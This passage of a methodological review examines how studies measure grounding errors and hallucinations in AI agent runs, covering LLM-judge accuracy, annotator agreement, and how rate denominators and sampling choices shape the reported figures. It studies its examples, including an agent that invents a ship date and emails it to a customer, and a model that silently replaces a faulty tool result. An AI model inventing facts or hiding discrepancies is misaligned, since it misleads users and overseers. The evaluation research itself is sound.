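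Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. Suppose that 20% of a new set of runs contain hallucinations. On Trajel's figures, the judge would report

0.922 × 0.20 + 0.507 × 0.80 ≈ 0.59

or about 59%, nearly three times the true rate. Putting 0.59 into the correction returns 20%.

In practice, the correction is unreliable because it magnifies errors in its inputs. This judge would flag 51% of runs in a set with no hallucinations and 92% in a set where every run has one. True rates from 0% to 100% therefore correspond to judged rates that span only 41 percentage points, so an error of one point in the judged rate becomes 2.4 points after correction. The specificity was estimated from only 71 clean runs, and its 95% interval is about 38% to 61%. At a judged rate of 59%, that interval alone allows a true rate between zero and 37%.

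The correction also assumes that recall and specificity stay the same on the new data. To test this, the table applies the pooled recall and specificity to each of Trajel's own models separately, using counts reconstructed from each model's published rates.

| Model | Clean runs left alone | Judged rate | Corrected rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 6 | 14 of 20 | 64% | 33% | 52% |
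| Model 19 | 4 of 15 | 88% | 90% | 64% |
| Model 7 | 6 of 13 | 76% | 60% | 68% |
| Model 12 | 7 of 12 | 76% | 61% | 71% |
| Model 16 | 0 of 3 | 100% | 119% | 80% |
| Model 17 | 4 of 8 | 83% | 79% | 81% |

For five of the six models, the correction moves the rate further from the human rate. The numbers are small, but specificity seems to vary widely between models that answered the same questions in the same framework. The judge also changes the ranking, with Model 19 having the second-lowest rate according to the reviewers but the second-highest according to the judge.

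The assumption will be harder to defend outside Trajel because this judge saw the expected answer to every question, and nobody has those answers when an agent is doing real work.

### The judge behind MAST's percentages

The MAST percentages come from a judge that agreed more closely with human annotators. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model each trace with definitions of the 14 failure modes, and compared its labels with their human experts' labels on held-out traces. They then added worked examples from the human-labelled data to the prompt.

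| Prompt | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 89% | 62% | 68% | 0.58 |
| With examples | 94% | 77% | 83% | 0.77 |

The gain is large, but it was measured on a small test set. The experts labelled 21 traces in their agreement studies, so the held-out set had at most 21. With 14 decisions per trace, it contained at most about 46 positive labels, and the rise in recall means the judge found around seven more of them.

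The figures for the better prompt imply that the judge wrongly assigned a mode in about 3% of the cases where it was absent. This specificity is far better than in Trajel, but it applies to each mode separately. If the errors are independent across the 14 modes, the judge will assign at least one mode to about a third of runs that have no failures.

According to the paper's methods section, the kappa of 0.79 on new systems measures agreement between human annotators on OpenManus and Magentic-One. Readers sometimes attribute it to the judge, which is an easy mistake because the introduction mentions it in the same sentence as the judge's 0.77. The methods section gives no figure for the judge on those two systems.

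Of the 1,642 traces, 400 come from two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. The judge labelled these traces, but neither model appears in the human-annotated batches. Trajel's results suggest that a judge's error rate can change considerably from one model to the next.

### When people disagree with each other

In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well human annotators agreed with each other and with an LLM judge. They ran agents on reasoning benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol label 2,857 wrong attempts with 17 error codes. One code, "observation integration", covers tool results that the agent ignored, misread or contradicted. Two people separately labelled a sample of failed runs. Excluding runs with invalid tasks or uncertain outcomes left 42 runs, which with 17 codes per run gave 714 yes-or-no decisions for each pair of labellers.

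| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 86.8% | 0.472 (0.393–0.554) |
| Judge and human, average of two | 88.0% | 0.538 (0.470–0.602) |

The judge's average agreement with the annotators, 0.538, is mediocre on its own, but the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.472, which suggests that the judge is about as good a second reader as another person. The average combines two rather different results. The judge agreed with one annotator on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%, a lower percentage than the annotators reached with each other. It seems to have applied the codes much as the first annotator did, but the data don't show which annotator was right.

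An LLM judge can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two annotators independently make mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no decisions each, and the judge makes none. The annotators then agree with each other on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of decisions, and the judge agrees with each of them on 90%. The judge is the most accurate of the three, even though its agreement is below 100%. Kappa doesn't show whether annotators disagree because of mistakes like these or because they understand a code differently. In the second case, there may be no correct label for the judge to find.

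A majority vote among several people can remove isolated slips. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues had three people sort 60 steps by function, such as planning or verification. The people agreed with each other on 63.2% of steps and with the judge on 76.0%. The judge agreed with the majority on 90.9%, with a kappa of 0.868. We would expect this pattern if many of the human disagreements were slips. However, the 90.9% figure somewhat overstates the judge's agreement, because it excludes five steps on which the people had no majority, and these were probably the hardest.

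On another 60 steps, the annotators could see the judge's label before choosing their own. Their agreement with it was 67.2%, no higher than on the steps where they couldn't see it. This gives no sign that the label swayed them, although the two sets of steps may have differed in difficulty. The result slightly eases the concern that Trajel's reviewers were swayed by the judge's verdict, which they had in their files.

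Zhou and colleagues do not report kappa for each error code, and a pooled kappa can be misleading because some codes are very common. For example, the judge marked a reasoning error in 83.2% of the wrong attempts. Two labellers who ticked that code for every run and nothing else would have a pooled kappa of 1 without distinguishing between any of the runs. The pooled kappa of 0.538 therefore doesn't establish that the judge and the human annotators agree about misread tool results.

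In a study of robot teams, the kappa for hallucination could not be calculated at all. Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, simulated teams of robots with different camera views and private facts. The robots had to vote on whether a task, such as serving a sandwich, was safe. Two LLM judges labelled 360 runs, and one of their labels was for decisions driven by a hallucination. Two people labelled 12 of the runs, and neither marked a decisive hallucination in any of them. Their observed agreement is 100%, but so is their chance agreement, so

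κ = (1 − 1) / (1 − 1)

which is undefined. The 12 runs provide no evidence that people can recognise a decisive hallucination consistently, since there may have been none to recognise. In the study's results, hallucinations drove between 3% and 10% of decisions, depending on the setting. At a rate of 6%, a sample of 12 runs would contain no case about 48% of the time.

The two judges agreed on 94% of runs for this label, but their kappa was only 0.25 because they seldom flagged the same runs. The label affects the rest of the study, because Teymoorianfard and colleagues exclude hallucination-driven runs from their main analysis of communication failures. Agreement was higher, both between the judges and between the human annotators, on the more concrete question of whether a robot had shared a necessary fact too late. Kappa for that label was 0.78 between the judges and 1.00 between the humans.

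People can also agree closely about single steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) collected more than 67,000 labels on runs of agents that operate a desktop computer. Annotators recorded which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Kappa between two annotators ranged from 0.847 for feasibility to 0.987 for the subgoal. The written guidelines settle many borderline cases in advance; for instance, a step can't count as progress on an infeasible subgoal. Annotators also spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, compared with 8 to 12 minutes per run in Trajel.

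The best judge identified the subgoal almost as well as the human annotators, with an F1 of 97.0% against 98.4%, but was much worse at judging feasibility (61.9% against 91.6%). It labeled 5.1% of steps infeasible, while the annotators labeled 15.3%. None of these labels is for grounding errors, but a tendency to label blocked subgoals as achievable would also be a serious fault in a judge of grounding.

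### Detectors and silently replaced tool results

Some researchers use rule-based detectors instead of LLM judges. These programs label a trace by searching it for a pattern, so they always give the same trace the same label. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tests how well such labels describe what happened. Eight models solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls, usually off by one or two. The prompt did not mention that the calculator could fail.

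In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead, without repeating the call or mentioning the discrepancy, and solved the problem. Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. One of their detectors searches the rest of the trace for the wrong value, and it correctly recorded that the error had not spread. Another counts a result as verified only if the model repeats the call, so it recorded no verification. Someone who saw only the second label would wrongly conclude that the model had accepted the calculator's answer.

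Silent overrides made up 57% of Claude Opus 4.8's faults where the trace showed which value the model went on to use. Across the eight models, this share ranged from 10% for Nemotron 3 Ultra (101 of 1,006) to 85% for Mistral Large 3 (201 of 237).

These cases would also be hard for an LLM judge of grounding to label. The 6 contradicts the latest observation but follows from the arithmetic in the question, and the question is also part of the evidence set. Either label could be justified when checking for ignored tool results.

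The verification detector also made the opposite mistake of giving credit for a check that wasn't one, for example when a model stuck in a loop kept repeating the same call. This accounted for 12 of its 14 disagreements with one of the researchers, who reviewed its labels for 81 runs. The researcher agreed with the other 67 labels (82.7%), but kappa was only 0.29 because most of the runs contained no verification.

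Two other annotators, who had seen none of the labels, agreed no better on verification. They gave the same answer for 30 of 40 runs, again with a kappa of 0.29. Adeniji and colleagues also showed them 60 individual faults. Where both gave a definite answer, they agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which value the model had carried forward, but in only 24 of 42 on whether it had replaced the value silently (κ = 0.17). Annotators could answer the first question by finding which number appears later in the trace, but for the second they also had to decide what counts as a re-check or an admission of error.

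The estimated rate of silent overrides depends on which annotator's labels are used to correct the detector's count. The detector flagged 1,020 of 3,168 decidable faults from seven of the models as silent overrides, or 32%. Adjusting for its precision and recall raises this to about 56% with one annotator's labels and about 34% with the other's. Most of the gap comes from eight faults after which the model repeated the identical call. The first annotator counted them as silent overrides, although the study's definition excludes them. Without them, both annotators' labels give about 34%.

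Simple extraction errors can change a result. One detector read "200-142-16" as 200, −142 and −16, so it missed that the model had reused a wrong value of 142. After Adeniji and colleagues improved the detector that tracks wrong values, the number of undecidable faults in one set of Nemotron runs fell from 56 to 6 out of 155, with no change to the traces. In a second experiment, on chemistry, the software that served the model gpt-oss-20b returned some of its tool calls as plain text, which ended those runs. On the questions without planted faults, the model scored 52% if those runs are counted as wrong answers and 97% if they are excluded.

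The chemistry questions required energies of molecules, which the models couldn't work out and had to look up. The models used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 decidable cases and repeated the lookup after only 2 of 718 faults. Answers based on those values are faithful to what the tool returned, so they are not grounding errors. Three of the models had repeated between 41% and 70% of the calculator's faulty calculations in the arithmetic problems, but no model repeated any in chemistry. A verification rate measured on one task may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

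### Ways to improve a judge

Adding examples to the prompt has the clearest measured benefit, raising kappa from 0.58 to 0.77 for MAST's judge. Researchers have tested other changes on different measures, so the gains can't be ranked.

Changing what the judge reads, or in what order, can help a great deal. Nam and colleagues' judge agreed with people much more often when it listed the visible evidence first. Barke and colleagues' judge recognised misread tool output more reliably when it was given specific violations along with its checklist. Both changes give the judge the evidence that a grounding label depends on, which the Trajel prompt apparently did not.

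The results for step-by-step reading are mixed. It helped judges find the responsible step in Who&When, and checking each span separately produced the best scores on TRAIL. *OSWorld-Pro*, however, moved away from step-by-step reading. It began with a separate question for every step and subgoal, then tried one request per step with a memory of earlier answers. It finally put the whole run into a single request because the judge was mostly reusing information from its earlier answers. It reports no scores for the abandoned versions, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

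The evidence that using several judges helps is weak. Teymoorianfard and colleagues average the labels of two judges without testing whether the average agrees with human annotators better than either judge does alone. In Soni's study of ignored tool results, two LLM judges agreed with each other more than with a rule-based program. The program may have been wrong, or the two models may share a bias. A second judge can expose inconsistent labels, but it does little to catch errors that both judges make.

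A different approach is to ask the judge a broader question. The software behind Trajel also records five yes-or-no flags at the end of each run, including one for clear and justified reasoning. Hallucinations occurred in 94.3% of runs without that flag and 9.1% of runs with it. Badave and colleagues report an AUC of 0.908 for the flag, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge's yes-or-no label has an AUC of about 0.71, the average of its recall and specificity, so the flag is a much better predictor. But asking whether an agent justified its answer is close to asking whether the answer was grounded, so the flag may be another judgement of the same thing rather than the independent warning signal that Badave and colleagues propose.

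The remaining option is to have people label a random sample of the same runs that the judge has labelled. This avoids the assumption that error rates carry over from another dataset. The judge's labels on the full set then serve to reduce the sampling error. For a very large set, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels without the judge, where r is the correlation between the two sets of labels. In Trajel, r is 0.47, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's are about as informative as 129 human labels alone. If r were 0.77, roughly what MAST's kappa suggests, they would be worth about 245.

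An LLM judge's contribution depends on its agreement with human reviewers, which has to be measured first, and the reviewers should not see the judge's labels while they work. One member of Adeniji's team reviewed 90 runs with the automatic labels visible, and for 67 of them confirmed all the labels in a single step. The detector for correct answers reached 100% agreement in that review, but all of those agreements came from these 67 runs.

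A sample large enough to estimate the overall rate can still be too small to estimate the rates of rare error types. At the frequency human reviewers found in Trajel, 100 runs would contain about eight referential errors.

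## Why the published rates of grounding error differ

Yao and colleagues attributed none of ReAct's failed runs to hallucination, while Badave and colleagues found hallucinations in 68.3% of the runs in Trajel. Published rates differ partly because some agents make more grounding errors than others. In Trajel, reviewers applied one set of definitions to much the same questions, and the rate still ranged from 52.4% to 81.0% across six models. Errors by LLM judges add to the difference. But a good part of the difference comes from how researchers define, sample and count errors, and would remain even if every label were correct.

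### One run under six schemes

In the first section's example run about a customer's order, the agent read a record with the status "pending" and no ship date, wrote "It shipped on 3 May", and emailed this to the customer. None of the six teams in the table labelled this run, but their definitions show which labels an annotator could justify for the false statement at step 3.

| Scheme | Labels that fit | Deciding definition | Labels allowed |
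|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues (ReAct) | Hallucination, or reasoning error | "Hallucinated reasoning trace or facts"; "Wrong reasoning trace" | One per run |
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | None clearly; perhaps no or incomplete verification | The agent leaves out checks | Several per run |
| Deshpande and colleagues (TRAIL) | Tool output misinterpretation, or tool-related hallucination | "misinterpretation of retrieved context"; agents "invent tool outputs" | Several per span |
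| Liu and colleagues (AgentHallu) | Summary, reasoning or planning error | "Misrepresent context via summarization"; "Incorrect factual inference over context"; "Introduce nonexistent or misleading facts" | One per run |
| Barke and colleagues (AgentRx) | Misinterpretation of tool output, or invention | Reasoning that contradicts the tool output; a claim "absent from all evidence available up to that step" | One per run |
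| Badave and colleagues (Trajel) | Factual and referential | A claim "contradicted by ground-truth data"; a reference to something absent from earlier steps | Several per run |

In most of the schemes, at least two labels fit the error, because the statement contradicts the status and also adds a date. Barke and colleagues try to prevent such ties with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, but the order run meets the criteria for both invention and misinterpretation. It is an invention because the date is a specific claim that appears nowhere in the evidence, and the agent relied on it when it wrote the email. It is also a misinterpretation, because the agent had received a relevant tool output and reasoned in a way that contradicted it. When three annotators separately labelled 30 runs with these categories, their mean kappa was 0.89, so they evidently shared a way of choosing between categories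 that is not in the checklist.

The three AgentHallu labels that fit the order run belong to different main categories. One team could report the run as a retrieval failure, another as a reasoning failure and a third as a planning failure, even if all three used the published definitions.

Trajel's human reviewers can record both parts of the error. Its LLM judge uses different definitions: factual errors include fabricated information that the context does not support, and referential errors are mentions of entities, systems or tools that don't exist. The judge would therefore probably label the invented date a factual error, while a human reviewer following the paper's definitions would label it both factual and referential. They would agree that the run contains a hallucination but disagree about its type.

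An example from Badave and colleagues shows how the count of referential hallucinations can be too low. They label the Chiller 6 run procedural and factual, but the summarizing agent also began "Based on the results" when no tool had returned any, which fits their definition of a referential hallucination.

### What researchers divide by

Barke and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-4o on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench and analysed the 39 runs that failed. Misread tool output was the critical failure in eight of them. They published this as 20.5% of failed runs, which is equivalent to 7.0% of all runs. The share of all runs with a misreading could be higher than 7.0%, because they did not label the 76 successful runs.

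Other studies divide by the number of error labels, or by the number of chances the agent had to make the error. The same set of errors can therefore give different rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that annotators read 100 runs, 20 of which failed. The agent had to use six tool results in each run, so it had 600 chances to make a grounding error. The annotators find 24 grounding errors, spread over 12 failed runs and 6 successful ones, and 96 errors of other kinds.

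| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |
| All runs | 18 ÷ 100 | 18% |
| Error labels | 24 ÷ 120 | 20% |
| Chances to err | 24 ÷ 600 | 4% |

The highest rate is 15 times the lowest. The rates also change differently when the agent improves, and some can rise even though it makes the same number of grounding errors. If its developers eliminate half of the other errors, the share of labels that are grounding errors rises from 20% to 33% (24 of 72). If they instead fix the eight failed runs that had no grounding error, the share of failed runs with a grounding error rises from 60% to 100%.

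The share of all runs is steadier, but it depends on the length of the task. If an agent errs on a share p of its chances, independently each time, and a run has n chances, then

share of runs with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 4%, this gives at least one error in 22% of runs with 6 chances and 87% of runs with 50. The example has 18% rather than 22% because its errors are concentrated in fewer runs. An operator who wants to know how many customers will receive a false statement needs the share of all runs that contain an error. To compare two agents on tasks of different lengths, researchers need the rate per chance, which few studies of natural runs can provide.

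### Which runs are in the sample

A sample of only failed runs will have a higher error rate than a sample of ordinary runs, so it overstates how often runs go wrong. Wang, Feng and colleagues found a harmful error in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones in TELBench, a deep-research benchmark.

Filtering runs for difficulty can also change the rate. In AgentHallu, 443 of the 693 runs (63.9%) count as hallucinated, but Liu and colleagues had discarded every run on which four model judges fully agreed. The judges agree on a clean run if all four call it clean, but on a hallucinated run they must also name the same step, which is harder. The filter therefore probably removed a larger share of the clean runs and raised the rate. The 63.9% describes the contents of the benchmark, and its closeness to Trajel's 68.3% is a coincidence.

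Tests aimed at known weaknesses can give a high rate for the same reason. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) studied an agent that queries biological databases through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. They looked for calls that appear to succeed but return incomplete or ambiguous results without warning the agent or the user. A model searched documentation, release notes and bug reports for suspected faults, then wrote test queries for each one. Two of the researchers checked 198 of the test cases by hand and found that 91 (46%) were real failures. Singh and colleagues warn that the proportions depend on how they found the candidates. The 46% is the share of checked suspected failures that were real, and a biologist's ordinary queries might run into these faults far less often.

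### One label or several

In Trajel, 48.7% of the hallucinated runs have more than one type of hallucination. The reviewers assigned 247 type labels to 154 runs, so a rule of one label per run would have discarded 93 labels. It would also have changed the ranking of the types in a way that depends on which types the annotators preferred. Factual hallucinations occur in 65 runs, and at least 27 of these also contain a procedural one. Annotators who always chose "procedural" in such cases would have reported factual hallucinations in at most 38 runs.

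The choice of denominator matters more when a run can have several labels. In Trajel, the 95 procedural hallucinations make up 38.5% of the labels, the figure that Badave and colleagues emphasise, but they occur in 62% of the hallucinated runs.

Counting only the critical failure in each run can leave out most of the failures marked. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, but their published percentages use only the 44 critical ones, which leaves out about 85%. In τ-bench, they marked 52 failures in 39 runs, so the same rule left out only a quarter.

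Run length does not explain this, since the median run is about as long in both sets. Repeated entries may explain part of it. Barke and colleagues print the annotations for one Magentic-One run with 22 marked failures, and eight of the entries have the same description: the web-browsing agent did not get information for the specified date. These could count as one error or eight, depending on the convention used. Marking every error can inflate a study's count through repeats, just as easily as using one label per run can hide distinct errors.

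### The step or the final answer

The schemes also differ in how they treat an answer that is correct by luck. If the parcel had left on 3 May, the order run would not count as hallucinated under AgentHallu's answer-based rule. Barke and colleagues studied only failures, so they would not have labelled it. Yao and colleagues would count it as a false positive. In Trajel, the run would lose the factual label, which requires a contradiction with the true data, but keep the referential one. TRAIL's label for misread tool output would still apply.

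An answer-based rule can produce a plausible total even when it misclassifies individual runs. In the 100-run example, it would count the 20 failed runs as hallucinated. That total is close to the 18 runs that contain a grounding error, but the rule wrongly includes eight runs and misses six.

Studies that define errors by the evidence can also report very different error rates for successful runs. Nam and colleagues found inadequate grounding in about 41% of the successful runs by their strongest web agent. In Trajel, reviewers found a hallucination in 2.3% of the runs that the software had marked as complete (apparently one of 43) and in 90.0% of the others.

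The tasks may explain some of this difference, since a maintenance agent that invents a sensor reading is unlikely to finish its job properly. But the completion flag, like Trajel's flag for clear reasoning, may partly measure the same thing as the hallucination labels. This is possible even though reviewers are instructed not to treat failure as hallucination without clear evidence of fabrication.

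### Attempts at a common scheme

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for agent evaluations. It has six decisions that an agent can make at any point (act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover) and nine categories of failure. For each failure, two further fields record the kind of mistake, such as a misread observation, and its impact, such as a wrong final state or no effect.

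The two fields, mistake and impact, let annotators record a grounding error even when the agent's answer happens to be right. In the order run, an annotator would record a misread observation as the mistake and a wrong final state as the impact, because the database now contains a false note. If the parcel had in fact left on 3 May, the annotator would record the same mistake with a different impact. Researchers could then use the same labels to count both all grounding errors and only the harmful ones.

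The list of categories is less useful for this purpose. Mazaheri and Mazaheri write that they adopt AgentRx's nine categories with minor changes in terminology, but their list differs substantially. It adds looping, unsafe trust of outside content and contaminated memory, and omits system failures, blocked access and, most importantly, the invention of information. The field for the kind of mistake has no value for invention either. If an agent quotes the shop's delivery times without looking them up, the error can't be recorded as a misread observation, because there was no observation to misread. The scheme can therefore record misreading but not invention, the other main form of grounding error.

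Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested the vocabulary on 400 short traces that Claude Opus 4.7 had written and labelled, with no human check. When eight models received the list of labels, they chose the intended one 69% to 95% of the time. When the models described the failure in their own words and a program translated each description into a label, agreement fell to between 54% and 62%. The translation was not validated, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, the drop suggests that agreement is high partly because the models choose from a list, which would apply to any scheme that gives its judges a fixed list.

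When the models had the list, they also named the exact step in only 9% to 15% of the traces, but came within one step in 77% to 94%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect that the near misses come from a difference in convention, such as whether to count steps from zero or one, or whether to assign an error to the tool call or to the result after it. If they are right, two studies could use identical categories and still appear to disagree about where nearly every error occurred.

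Barke and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running AgentRx on 1,022 traces from another team's collection, MAST, without changing AgentRx's code. Of these traces, 7.6% received a category that has no counterpart in MAST: invalid calls, unsupported requests, blocked access or system failures. The 7.6% does not include traces for which MAST has only a loosely similar label, as in the order run. A model assigned all the categories, and there were no human labels of the same kind to check them against.

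Neither scheme records where incomplete information entered the chain between database and agent. Singh and colleagues distinguish seven possible locations, from the database itself to the agent's interpretation. Of their 91 failures, 52 arose in the programming interface to the database and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects this interface to the agent. In their example, the interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records". The agent repeats its evidence faithfully but implies, without support, that the list is complete. One annotator could reasonably blame the agent and another the interface. A field for the location would let annotators record the incomplete result separately from the agent's claim.

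None of these proposals specifies a denominator or a way of sampling runs, so two teams using the same labels could still publish rates as far apart as the 60% and 4% in the example.

### Runs from deployed systems

The Flash runs that Barke and colleagues labelled come closest to evidence from a deployed system. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes Flash's work as real-world incident management. Among 42 runs with at least one agent failure, the critical failure was misread tool output in 14 and invented information in 4, together 43% of the runs.

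The 43% is a share of 42 failed Flash runs, and Barke and colleagues do not report how many runs there were in total. If there were 100, at least 18% had a critical grounding error, and if there were 2,000, at least 0.9% did. The 43% could therefore come from an agent that engineers should not rely on or from one that rarely misleads them.

An operator could produce the missing figure by labelling a random sample of all runs from a given period, including those that nobody complained about. Labels that depend on the final answer are hard to apply to such a sample without reference answers, but labels that depend on the evidence require only a complete trace.

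### What a comparable study has to report

Readers can compare two published rates only if both studies report the following:

- The counts behind the rate: grounding errors, runs that contain one, successful and failed runs separately, and the number of steps or tool results on which the agent could have erred.
- How the researchers chose the runs, and how many runs each filter removed.
- The exact definition, including whether it covers both contradiction and invention, and whether a correct final answer cancels the error.
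- How many labels a run or step may have, which label takes precedence when two fit, and how repeated errors count.
- Who or what assigned the labels, what they could see, and how well they agreed on the grounding label itself. For an LLM judge, this means its recall and specificity on runs by the same agent.
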